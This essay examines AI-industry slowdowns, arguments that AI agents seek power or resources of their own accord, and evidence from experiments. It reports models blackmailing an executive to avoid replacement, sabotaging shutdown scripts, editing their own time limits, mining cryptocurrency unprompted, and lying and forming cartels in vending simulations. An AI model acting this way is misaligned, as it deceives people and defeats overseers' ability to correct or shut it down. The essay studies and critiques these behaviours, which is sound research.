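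Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown suits AI companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors can see more easily how a company will make money if it isn't spending everything on the race. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok finds this unlikely, because companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas everyone is arguing about AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, and his company would sell fewer chips if it did. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September pledges worried some firms that depend on these models.

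Profit explains Huang's position quite well, but it would also have explained Anthropic's if the company had carried on. An explanation that fits both a pause and a refusal to pause is hard to test. Rivalry is easier to test, because if it is the cause, companies should ask for rules that bind everyone and do much less on their own. Most of what happened in 2026 fits this. Anthropic weakened its own promise when it feared falling behind, then asked Congress for a law because voluntary steps weren't enough. OpenAI's researchers want the whole industry to agree on safety rules, since otherwise careful companies would lose to reckless ones.

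The November delay is the main exception, because Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else. It may have had a comfortable lead, or its managers may have cared enough about safety to accept some loss, which the race model also allows when enmity is low. The delay was short, and the company kept some research going.

Belief in growth is the hardest explanation to test, because people who praise growth often profit from it. Trump's scepticism may reflect a belief that faster technology is better, a fear of losing to China, or both. Either motive would have led him to say much the same thing.

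### Is faster AI inevitable?

People who call AI progress inevitable may mean that somebody will eventually build more capable systems, which may well be true. Pauses of a few weeks aren't evidence against it. They may also mean that nobody can change how fast it happens, but events in 2026 contradict that, at least for individual companies. Outsiders have some influence too. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of the year.

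It is much less clear whether anyone slowed the industry as a whole. While one company paused, others could go on training, hire its researchers or win its customers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally take lasting global coordination while the cost of training AI keeps falling. That is a serious difficulty, but what people will agree to can change when they learn something new or pass a law.

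Believing that progress is inevitable can also help make it so. Suppose two companies each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 2. Each company then does best by copying the other. Both will pause if they expect each other to pause. If they are convinced that the other will race, both will race, and the outcome will seem to confirm their belief.

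Suppose instead that racing against a company that has paused earns a company 4 rather than 2. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does, and trust is no longer enough. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining companies that break the rules. Altman's quick agreement with Amodei suggests the first situation, but both companies' worries about less careful rivals suggest the second.

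A court may also treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News. Governments could remove this legal obstacle by setting the limits themselves. Amodei wants public authorities to be able to block dangerous models, while OpenAI hasn't said what role governments should play or what should happen to a company that exceeds the cap.

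OpenAI has also promised to publish a rough measure of its models' intelligence, based on how well they predict the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this differently, so their results are hard to compare. In the race model, publishing capabilities can increase the danger, because a company that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. An agreement to slow down would depend more on letting outsiders check what each company is doing about safety. Amodei's proposal to place independent experts inside the companies is meant to allow such checks.

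## Would AI systems seek ever more resources of their own accord?

People pursue growth for profit, out of rivalry, or because they believe in it. An AI system might also accumulate money, electricity and computers to pursue its own goals, even if nobody told it to and no competitor was close. If that is likely, the pursuit of growth doesn't come only from the societies that build AI, and changing those societies wouldn't end it.

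The best-known early argument that AI systems would seek resources of their own accord comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would need no malice to do this, since it can't win games if it is unplugged, and a faster computer would find better moves. His later text *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that money would buy chess books and lessons, so the robot would look for ways to get it. It might rob people at cash machines, because nothing in its goal counts against theft.

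Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The robot doesn't have to feel hunger or anything else. It collects money because it calculates that it will play better chess with the money than without it, and it would stop if money no longer helped. It treats resources only as a means, unlike a person who treats growth as an end.

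Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into two claims. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. His list of such means includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In his famous example, an AI that wants only to make paperclips has a use for all the matter on Earth, including us. (The writer Ted Chiang reads the story as a portrait of capitalism.)

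Defenders of the claim say it holds for most goals, not all. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two exceptions: an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal.

### A hundred paperclips

An agent that wants endless paperclips needs endless metal. More surprisingly, an agent might also accumulate resources without end when we ask it for only 100 paperclips.

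Suppose the agent gives a value of 1 to having at least 100 paperclips and 0 to anything else. The expected value of a plan is then just the chance that it succeeds. The agent makes 100, counts them, and is 99 percent sure it has finished. The camera it used for counting may have been faulty, or a thief may come. Suppose that each further precaution, such as a better camera or a spare factory, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

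| Extra precautions | Certainty of success | Gain from the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 percent | – |
| 1 | 99.9 percent | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 99.99 percent | 0.09 points |
| 3 | 99.999 percent | 0.009 points |

The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an agent that cares about nothing else always has a reason to take one more precaution. Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using an example of a million paperclips instead of 100.

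The argument depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else matters to the agent. If the agent subtracts 0.05 points for each precaution, it takes two and stops, because the third would gain only 0.009. So even a small penalty can end the accumulation. But the penalty has to reflect the losses we care about. If it covers electricity but not land, the agent may build the spare factory on somebody's farm.

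The time it takes to gather resources can also be a reason not to gather them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent, Sia, who wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Sia has no reason to stop on the way to hoard resources or invent new technology, because you would have to wait longer for the milk.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in an essay for Human Progress that designers can avoid the problem by making every goal conditional. They would tell a system to pursue its goal only while it is running, and always subject to new instructions. They might add that any resistance to shutdown sets its reward to zero. This would probably work for a system that had exactly the goal its designers wrote down. But developers train today's language models on examples and rewards, and can't simply write a goal into them.

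Making an agent indifferent to shutdown is also harder than it looks. Suppose a robot values fetching coffee at 1 and shutdown at 0, and has a 95 percent chance of fetching the coffee successfully. The robot has a reason to resist shutdown. If its designers raise the value of shutdown to 1, the robot does better by switching itself off at once than by risking failure. If they set it at exactly 0.95, the robot has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to keep its off switch working.

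### A theorem about keeping options open

Arguments based on imaginary robots are open to the objection that people are projecting their own ambitions onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer this objection with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

In a simple example, an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can pick B or C. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we treat its rewards for A, B and C as three random draws from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. The right door is the better choice whenever the best outcome is B or C, which is two times in three. If A is permanent shutdown and the right door leads to a choice of 99 other outcomes, the right door is better 99 times in 100.

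Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, without assuming they are random, and consider every way of shuffling them among the outcomes. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and C. Two of these give A the highest reward, and the other four give it to B or C. They say something holds for "most" goals if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many shuffles favour it as oppose it. They prove that, under certain conditions, one action is optimal for most goals in this sense if the possibilities it opens up include a copy of all those the other action opens up.

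They define the power of a situation as roughly the best result an agent can get from it, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a situation that leads to only one outcome has a power of 0.5, and one in which the agent can pick the best of nine outcomes has a power of 0.9.

The theorem applies to the video game Pac-Man if arbitrary rewards replace the usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game freezes on a single screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations. So for most ways of assigning rewards, the best strategy avoids being caught straight away, even though hardly any of these rewards resemble the game's real score.

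The theorem applies only to agents that always choose optimally, in a world with a finite number of states. The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In the paper's main example, an agent that cares only about the next moment is equally likely to go left or right, because having more choices later is worth nothing to it. The theorem also gives every shuffle equal weight, though the authors acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

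"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Alexander Turner and colleagues, conjectures but does not prove that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Turner later wrote on the forum LessWrong that he fantasised about retracting the paper, though he stood by a 2022 follow-up that covers agents that don't choose optimally.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

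Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual argument runs together three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't establish the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The second claim doesn't establish the third either. Most people work for money, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

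A defender would say that this works for Thorstad because he has a conscience, which a machine might lack. Thorstad replies that a machine's goals can be slightly wrong without being monstrous. An AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea has a goal we didn't intend but no reason to overthrow us. To establish the third claim, defenders have to show that developers will build systems that care far too little about whether they harm people.

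There is some evidence that training can produce agents that pursue resources in unintended ways. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where there were many, cut them down as fast as possible in other places and caused deforestation. The first agent had come to treat keys as an end rather than a means, a mistake Omohundro's chess robot never makes with its resources.

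Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused, and said that the point was to save lives. This is decent evidence that a modern model doesn't take instructions as literally as the robots in the thought experiments, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do over several days with a bank account and a difficult task.

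One of his objections to the theorem uses a place he calls Dreamland. He adds a third door to the small case, leading to a network of 97 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If rewards are random, the best outcome lies behind this door 97 times in 100. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep, and we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we think this is silly because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of outcomes behind a door is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

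This objection is strong against the theorem but weaker against Omohundro's original argument. A paperclip maker has no use for Dreamland, since no state there contains any paperclips. It avoids shutdown for the same reason. The argument works best for agents that want to change the world outside them, and we can't tell whether an agent is one of those without knowing something about its goals.

Thorstad also asks why we should care about shuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal, but he would be no more dangerous than before. We need to know which goals training tends to produce, and we can't learn that from the theorem.

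### What if we know nothing about the goals?

Gallow grants the defenders their most questionable assumption, that an AI's desires might be anything at all, and asks what follows. In a single choice between two actions, he proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. He does find three biases when choices are more complicated:

- **Certainty.** Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.
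- **Later choices.** Sia is more likely to choose actions that can lead to further choices.
- **Stable desires.** In many situations, Sia is more likely to keep the same desires than to change them.

None of these is a bias towards acquiring resources. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what a more intelligent Sia would do.

A bias towards further choices isn't a bias towards survival either. Suppose that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If Sia survives, the same choice comes up again, for up to ten rounds. Sia can plan to take the safe option in any one of the ten rounds or never to take it, which makes 11 possible plans. Only one begins with the safe option, so if Sia is equally likely to follow any plan, the chance of playing Russian roulette in the first round is 10 in 11.

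Gallow also points out that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Defenders claim that money and computers put an agent in a better position to get what it wants later. They can reply that his model leaves this out, because a one-off choice between two unspecified actions includes nothing with that effect. The Russian roulette example does include later choices, but it gives each plan on a list an equal chance, which treats dying as no worse than living for most goals.

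Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence along these lines. He measures power by the range of prospects an agent can choose from, where a prospect gives the probability of each outcome. Suppose an agent with a random goal is choosing between two situations. If the first offers every prospect the second does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also widens the range in every direction, as extra money might, any agent that cares how things turn out is almost certain to choose it.

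Survival usually passes this test, because a living agent can have much the same prospect as a dead one by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information also passes, because the agent can always ignore it.

Gallow warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but trivial, since the ability to get what you want without giving anything up is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that an agent preferring the more powerful situation may give something up or take a risk to reach it.

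However, he shows that nobody can rank every situation by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation the agent can rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. In another it can give a favourite outcome a probability of one half, and the other three get one sixth each. Two agents with different goals would expect these values:

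| | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Agent that values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first agent is easy to please and wants protection from the one bad result, while the second is hard to please and wants a better chance of the one good result. Neither situation gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices. Most real choices are like this, because they open up some possibilities and close off others.

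The main exception is nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. If an agent values its best outcome at 1 and a failed attempt to gain such power at 0, then having that power is worth almost 1 to it. The agent does better to try only when its chance of success is greater than the value of what it already expects. An agent that expects 0.9 should try only if it is almost certain to win, while one that expects 0.1 should try even with a 15 percent chance. So an AI is less dangerous if it can't hope to dominate everyone, or if it can already get most of what it wants by cooperating.

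One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can gain power only if another loses some. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he isn't sure how hard it will be to give them good ones. Still, he notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be plenty to worry about.

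### Would an AI protect its goals?

If engineers change an AI's goal from making paperclips to making staples, it will make fewer paperclips, so it seems to have a reason to stop the engineers. An AI that protected its goals in this way would be hard to correct after a mistake.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in a 2025 paper, "A timing problem for instrumental convergence". They argue that being rational about means requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to anything it wants. For example, a woman who loses interest in becoming a pianist isn't irrational if she sells her piano.

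The obvious reply is that the agent decides before the change, when it still has the old goal. It is sensible to sell your piano once you no longer care about playing. But if a woman who longs to be a pianist takes a pill that she knows will remove the longing, she makes it less likely that she will achieve a goal she still has when she takes it. An AI that can predict the effects of an edit to its goals is in the same position. Southan and his co-authors show that dropping a goal isn't irrational in itself, but an agent that ranks its options by its present goal will still often rank the edit low.

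Gallow's model supports this reply. In one of his examples, Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will certainly lead it to the first prize. Keeping its desires lets Sia pick the better of two outcomes, so if its values for all three outcomes are set at random in the same way, keeping them is best two times in three, by the same arithmetic as the two doors. There are exceptions, such as a paperclip maker that can best serve its goal by giving it up, because somebody has promised it a million paperclips in return for wanting staples.

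### Wild machines and tame ones

Real chess programs have played better than any human for years, and none has tried to stop anyone from unplugging it. Boudry takes this as a sign that Omohundro mistook a feature of evolved creatures for a feature of intelligence. Animals that didn't try to stay alive left fewer descendants, so nearly every goal-directed creature we know cares about survival. We then imagine that a machine with a goal must care about survival too.

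The mistake is common. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that many describe AI in human terms. One stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on AI fearing death. A chess program doesn't resist being unplugged, because it represents only a chessboard. His robot also represents the computer it runs on and a world that contains money and off switches, and today's language models can describe all of these things.

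The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection could give AI systems selfish goals even if nobody intended it. In a 2023 paper, he described companies and armies competing to deploy AI and handing more and more decisions over to it. In his account, systems that are good at gaining influence and avoiding replacement would spread until most systems had these traits.

Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply that AI development resembles dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves. Developers decide which systems to copy and choose cooperative ones. If anything, chatbots have become too eager to please. Boudry accepts that selection without human control would be different. Systems that copied themselves across the internet for millions of rounds would become as hard to get rid of as weeds. He thinks governments should probably ban AI that can replicate itself.

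The comparison with dogs is a good answer as long as the breeders are free to choose. Hendrycks worries that AI developers aren't, because a company that insists on a tame but less effective system may lose its customers. Both sides agree that the danger comes from the pressures on a system and not from its intelligence alone, so they disagree mainly about how much control developers will keep.

### What language models have done

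Experiments can test whether language models seek survival or resources without being asked to. Tests that tell a model to maximise profit can't answer this, because the goal comes from the instruction. The most informative published tests mostly used models from 2025, which developers have since replaced with far more capable ones.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 models from several companies. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the company had no plans to replace the model or change its aims, no model blackmailed anyone.

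Boudry thinks the models were continuing a story. Every detail pointed towards blackmail, and colleagues in the emails lamented the shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed. Some models still resorted to blackmail when the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal, which supports his view. By Bostrom's argument, an agent would have almost no reason to survive in that case, because its replacement would serve the goal anyway, whereas a character in a thriller would still fight for its life.

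However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 7 percent when it wrote that it was being tested. We would expect the opposite if the model had only been playing along with an obvious fiction. Even if it was imitating a novel, the same behavior would be just as dangerous to an executive with a real secret.

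In a second group of tests, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. The instructions had said to "allow yourself to be shut down" if this happened. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Sabotage was much more common when the researchers left that instruction out.

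The models may just have been trying to finish the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with a prompt that clearly ranked shutdown above the maths, and the sabotage disappeared in the models they tried, including o3. Palisade later tested more models and prompts, and found that some models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered after explicit instructions not to. Resistance increased when the prompt suggested that the model would never run again. The unfinished task explains much of this behaviour, as instrumental convergence would predict, but it doesn't explain that increase.

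Evidence about resources is thinner. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that when its automated research system's experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. At the end of 2025, researchers working with Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had used their chips to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to. They noticed only because of a firewall alarm. This looks much like the chess robot going out to earn money, but it is one case from one training run, and the report doesn't show that the agent had any plan for the proceeds. Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that more capable agents will also take drastic steps that nobody requested, but these incidents don't show how often this happens or why.

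A 2025 simulation by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami comes closest to a controlled test of whether AI systems accumulate resources of their own accord. Language models controlled characters on a grid that used up energy, died when it ran out, and could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack one another. The researchers did not tell them to survive. When food was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked others in more than 80 percent of cases. The share of characters that obeyed an instruction to fetch treasure fell from 100 percent to 33 percent when they had to cross a deadly poison zone to reach it.

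But when food was plentiful, the characters shared it and had offspring. That is some evidence against a general urge to hoard, although a grid with food on it resembles many games and stories in the models' training data. A more direct test would be to give a model all the computing power its task needs, make more available, and record how much it takes.

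## Do AI systems take their pursuit of growth from the economy that builds them?

If a model took far more computing power than its task needed, we would still have to find out where the habit came from. Acquiring extra resources might be useful to almost any capable agent, according to the argument for instrumental convergence, or the model might have picked up the habit from a society that prizes growth. People who blame the economy make three different claims. Some say that fears about AI actually describe companies. Others say that AI systems trained in a growth-driven economy will learn to seek growth. A third claim is that competition between firms could produce endless growth even if no programmer or owner wanted it.

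### Companies as the machines people fear

Elon Musk once described an AI that picks strawberries and ends up destroying civilisation by covering the Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that technology companies already behave like this, trying to grow exponentially until they have no competitors left, whatever the side effects. He thinks technology billionaires imagine a ruthless superintelligence, "a devil in their own image", because ruthlessness is what they know. The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We’re Not Talking About* cites his 2021 remark that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

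In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. Each has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, and all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue. A company that fails at this goes bust, or a bigger one takes it over. A company can replace its workers and even its chief executive, so it can go on pursuing revenue long after its founders have left.

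Boing Boing (2017) presented the talk as another diagnosis of projection, in which technology bosses fear that computers will behave like their own companies. But the point about bankruptcy and takeovers doesn't depend on anybody's psychology.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang. He accepts that a superintelligence might resemble a company. Many people at Facebook know that friendships outside the internet matter, he says, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligence might be in a similar position. He disagrees that this resemblance is evidence that superintelligence is imaginary. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argues, but that is no reason to conclude that engineers will never build one.

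Finding a psychological cause for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, either. Alexander describes amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must be projecting, and then learn that he is abusing them. He adds that the worry about AI didn't start with billionaires, and names Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as its originators. It is older than that. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, warned that machines were evolving faster than living things and might one day keep us as we keep horses and dogs. (Chiang could reply that 1863 was hardly a year without capitalism.)

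Some of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang's real subject was companies, not computers. That is fair to most of the essay, which ends by asking businesses to behave better. But Chiang also writes that the fears about AI, though sincere, needn't reflect a real threat, and that a superintelligence could just as well spend all its time proving theorems. Those claims need evidence about machines, and the evidence he gave was that the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that had mastered the board game Go, were no use for physical tasks. That tells us little about the systems of 2026. His comparison may even support the people he criticises, because companies can be hard to stop even though they are made up of people with consciences.

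### Does an economy's goal become a model's goal?

The economist Daniel O'Neill and four co-authors argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) that if people build advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth, they will be "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A superintelligent system might then treat people as raw material for its own expansion.

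Most of their evidence is about incentives. They describe companies competing for profit, data and market dominance, and cite figures showing that the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. They also compare 417 occupations to see whether AI threatens the jobs people enjoy. None of this evidence measures what a model pursues, so the claim that models take the goal of growth from the economy is still a hypothesis.

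An economy that pursues growth won't necessarily build AI systems that pursue it too, because a process can select for one thing and produce something that pursues another. Evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Developers train a language model mostly to predict text, and then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Neither step uses GDP as a target. So far, the most visible effect of commercial pressure on chatbots is that they flatter their users, which is sometimes harmful but isn't a desire for growth.

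AI systems could take on the economy's pursuit of growth in more specific ways. A customer can tell an AI agent to make as much money as possible. A developer can reward a model for winning sales or keeping people's attention. A model might also pick up ambition from the business plans and management books in its training data. Researchers have tested the first two.

Changing the economic system might also help less than O'Neill and colleagues hope. If instrumental convergence holds, even an AI that works for a vaccination charity has a reason to accumulate money.

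### Telling a model to make money

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson run Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents manage businesses. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and arrange for somebody to fill the machine. Its score was its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold goods.

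Over five runs each, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged $335, less than it started with. A person who had never seen the task reached $844. All the models had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business after about 18 days, found that it was still paying the $2 fee, and tried to contact the FBI.

When the language models lost track of their instructions, they traded less, and on average every model stopped selling anything before the end. If they had a strong general tendency to accumulate, we might expect them to have traded more. But an agent this clumsy could fail to get rich however much it tried, so the result is only mild evidence against such a tendency.

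Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a more telling incident, in which a customer asked an agent to include scores for "trust" and "business" in every message. This one request was enough to distract the agent from making money. It seemed to prioritize improving the scores far above profit, and it offered the customer credit that amounted to a terrible loan.

Later models are much better at the game. In the second version of the test, models were told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance after a year, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 also invented quotes from other distributors, telling a supplier they were offering crisps at 50 to 80 cents a bag, and it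 organised a price cartel in a version with competing machines.

Newer models don't always behave worse. Opus 4.6 and two of its successors had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these practices, Claude Opus 4.8 engaged only in price-fixing, and less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. It also earned less, though possibly for reasons other than its honesty. Andon Labs found that the model's longer reasoning forced it to compress its memory more than twice as often, and it also did poorly on an unrelated test.

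The old tactics then returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other simulated businesses, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy street in a simulated San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. It also made up supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It finished with a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude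 Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would do the same in a real business.

The instruction set the goal in these tests, but the models lied without being told to. The improvement in Opus 4.8 suggests that training can change which methods a model will use, so greater ability doesn't automatically lead to dishonesty. According to Retail Systems, the models recognized that they were in a simulation, and bluffing in a game is different from cheating a real supplier.

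### Training a model to win customers

Rewarding a model for commercial success may change its behaviour more deeply than an instruction would. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians, and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who read two versions of each text and chose one. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each version.

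A further model checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the shares it flagged before training and after training with the second method:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

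The researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful and did not reward falsehoods as such. Yet one model began to claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Harmful content, which included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour as well as false claims, rose in nine of ten comparisons.

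The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than it is. The 14 percent rise it reports in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The 6.3 percent gain in sales reported alongside it came from the other training method. The largest figure, a 189 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, while Llama's disinformation there fell.

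It is also unclear how much of the change came from competition. With the first training method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, but the share of customers it won barely changed. The main results compare the trained models only with the untrained ones, so some of the drift might come from retraining a small model on its own writing, regardless of which pitches won. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate these effects.

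Still, the gains extended from simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. A company could therefore make its model slightly less honest when it only meant to make it more persuasive. This is the best evidence for something like O'Neill's hypothesis, but the model picked up a salesman's habit of exaggeration from the market, and the experiment doesn't show that either model wanted to sell more.

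### Growth that nobody chose

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, describes a danger that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended. He imagines superintelligence arriving in an economy where governments leave nearly everything to markets. His argument starts from the money that a firm keeps to invest in itself:

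Retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Suppose two firms each have $100 million of capital and earn 10 percent a year on it. One pays half its earnings to its owners and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 5 percent a year. The other reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent. After 50 years, the first has about $1.1 billion and the second about $11.7 billion, or 91 percent of their combined capital. Economic selection produces this outcome without anyone having to prefer it. Pueyo traces this selection through each term in the equation.

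AI systems replace senior managers and others whose work needs great mental capacity, because firms that use AI grow faster. This removes managers who might have asked what the growth was for.

People may keep some jobs because human bodies are made of common materials, while machines need scarce metals. But firms use AI to manipulate what people want, through advertising and by getting workers to identify with their employer. People addicted to both consumption and work will accept less pay. Wages then fall to the minimum a person needs to survive and work, or to nothing if machines are cheaper.

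Owners used to choose which firms received capital, but automated trading systems now do much of that. A firm can't reinvest the dividends that households spend. Firms owned by other firms, or effectively by nobody, don't have to pay households anything, so they outgrow the rest.

With no dividends and almost no wages, people would buy very little, and firms would sell to one another instead. For example, a firm would mine iron to make steel for machines that mine more iron. Pueyo says that this demand "would serve no purpose", but selection would still favour the firms that grew fastest by meeting it.

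Such an economy would not necessarily collapse for lack of customers. In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy that grows steadily even though workers consume only necessities and all other output goes back into production.

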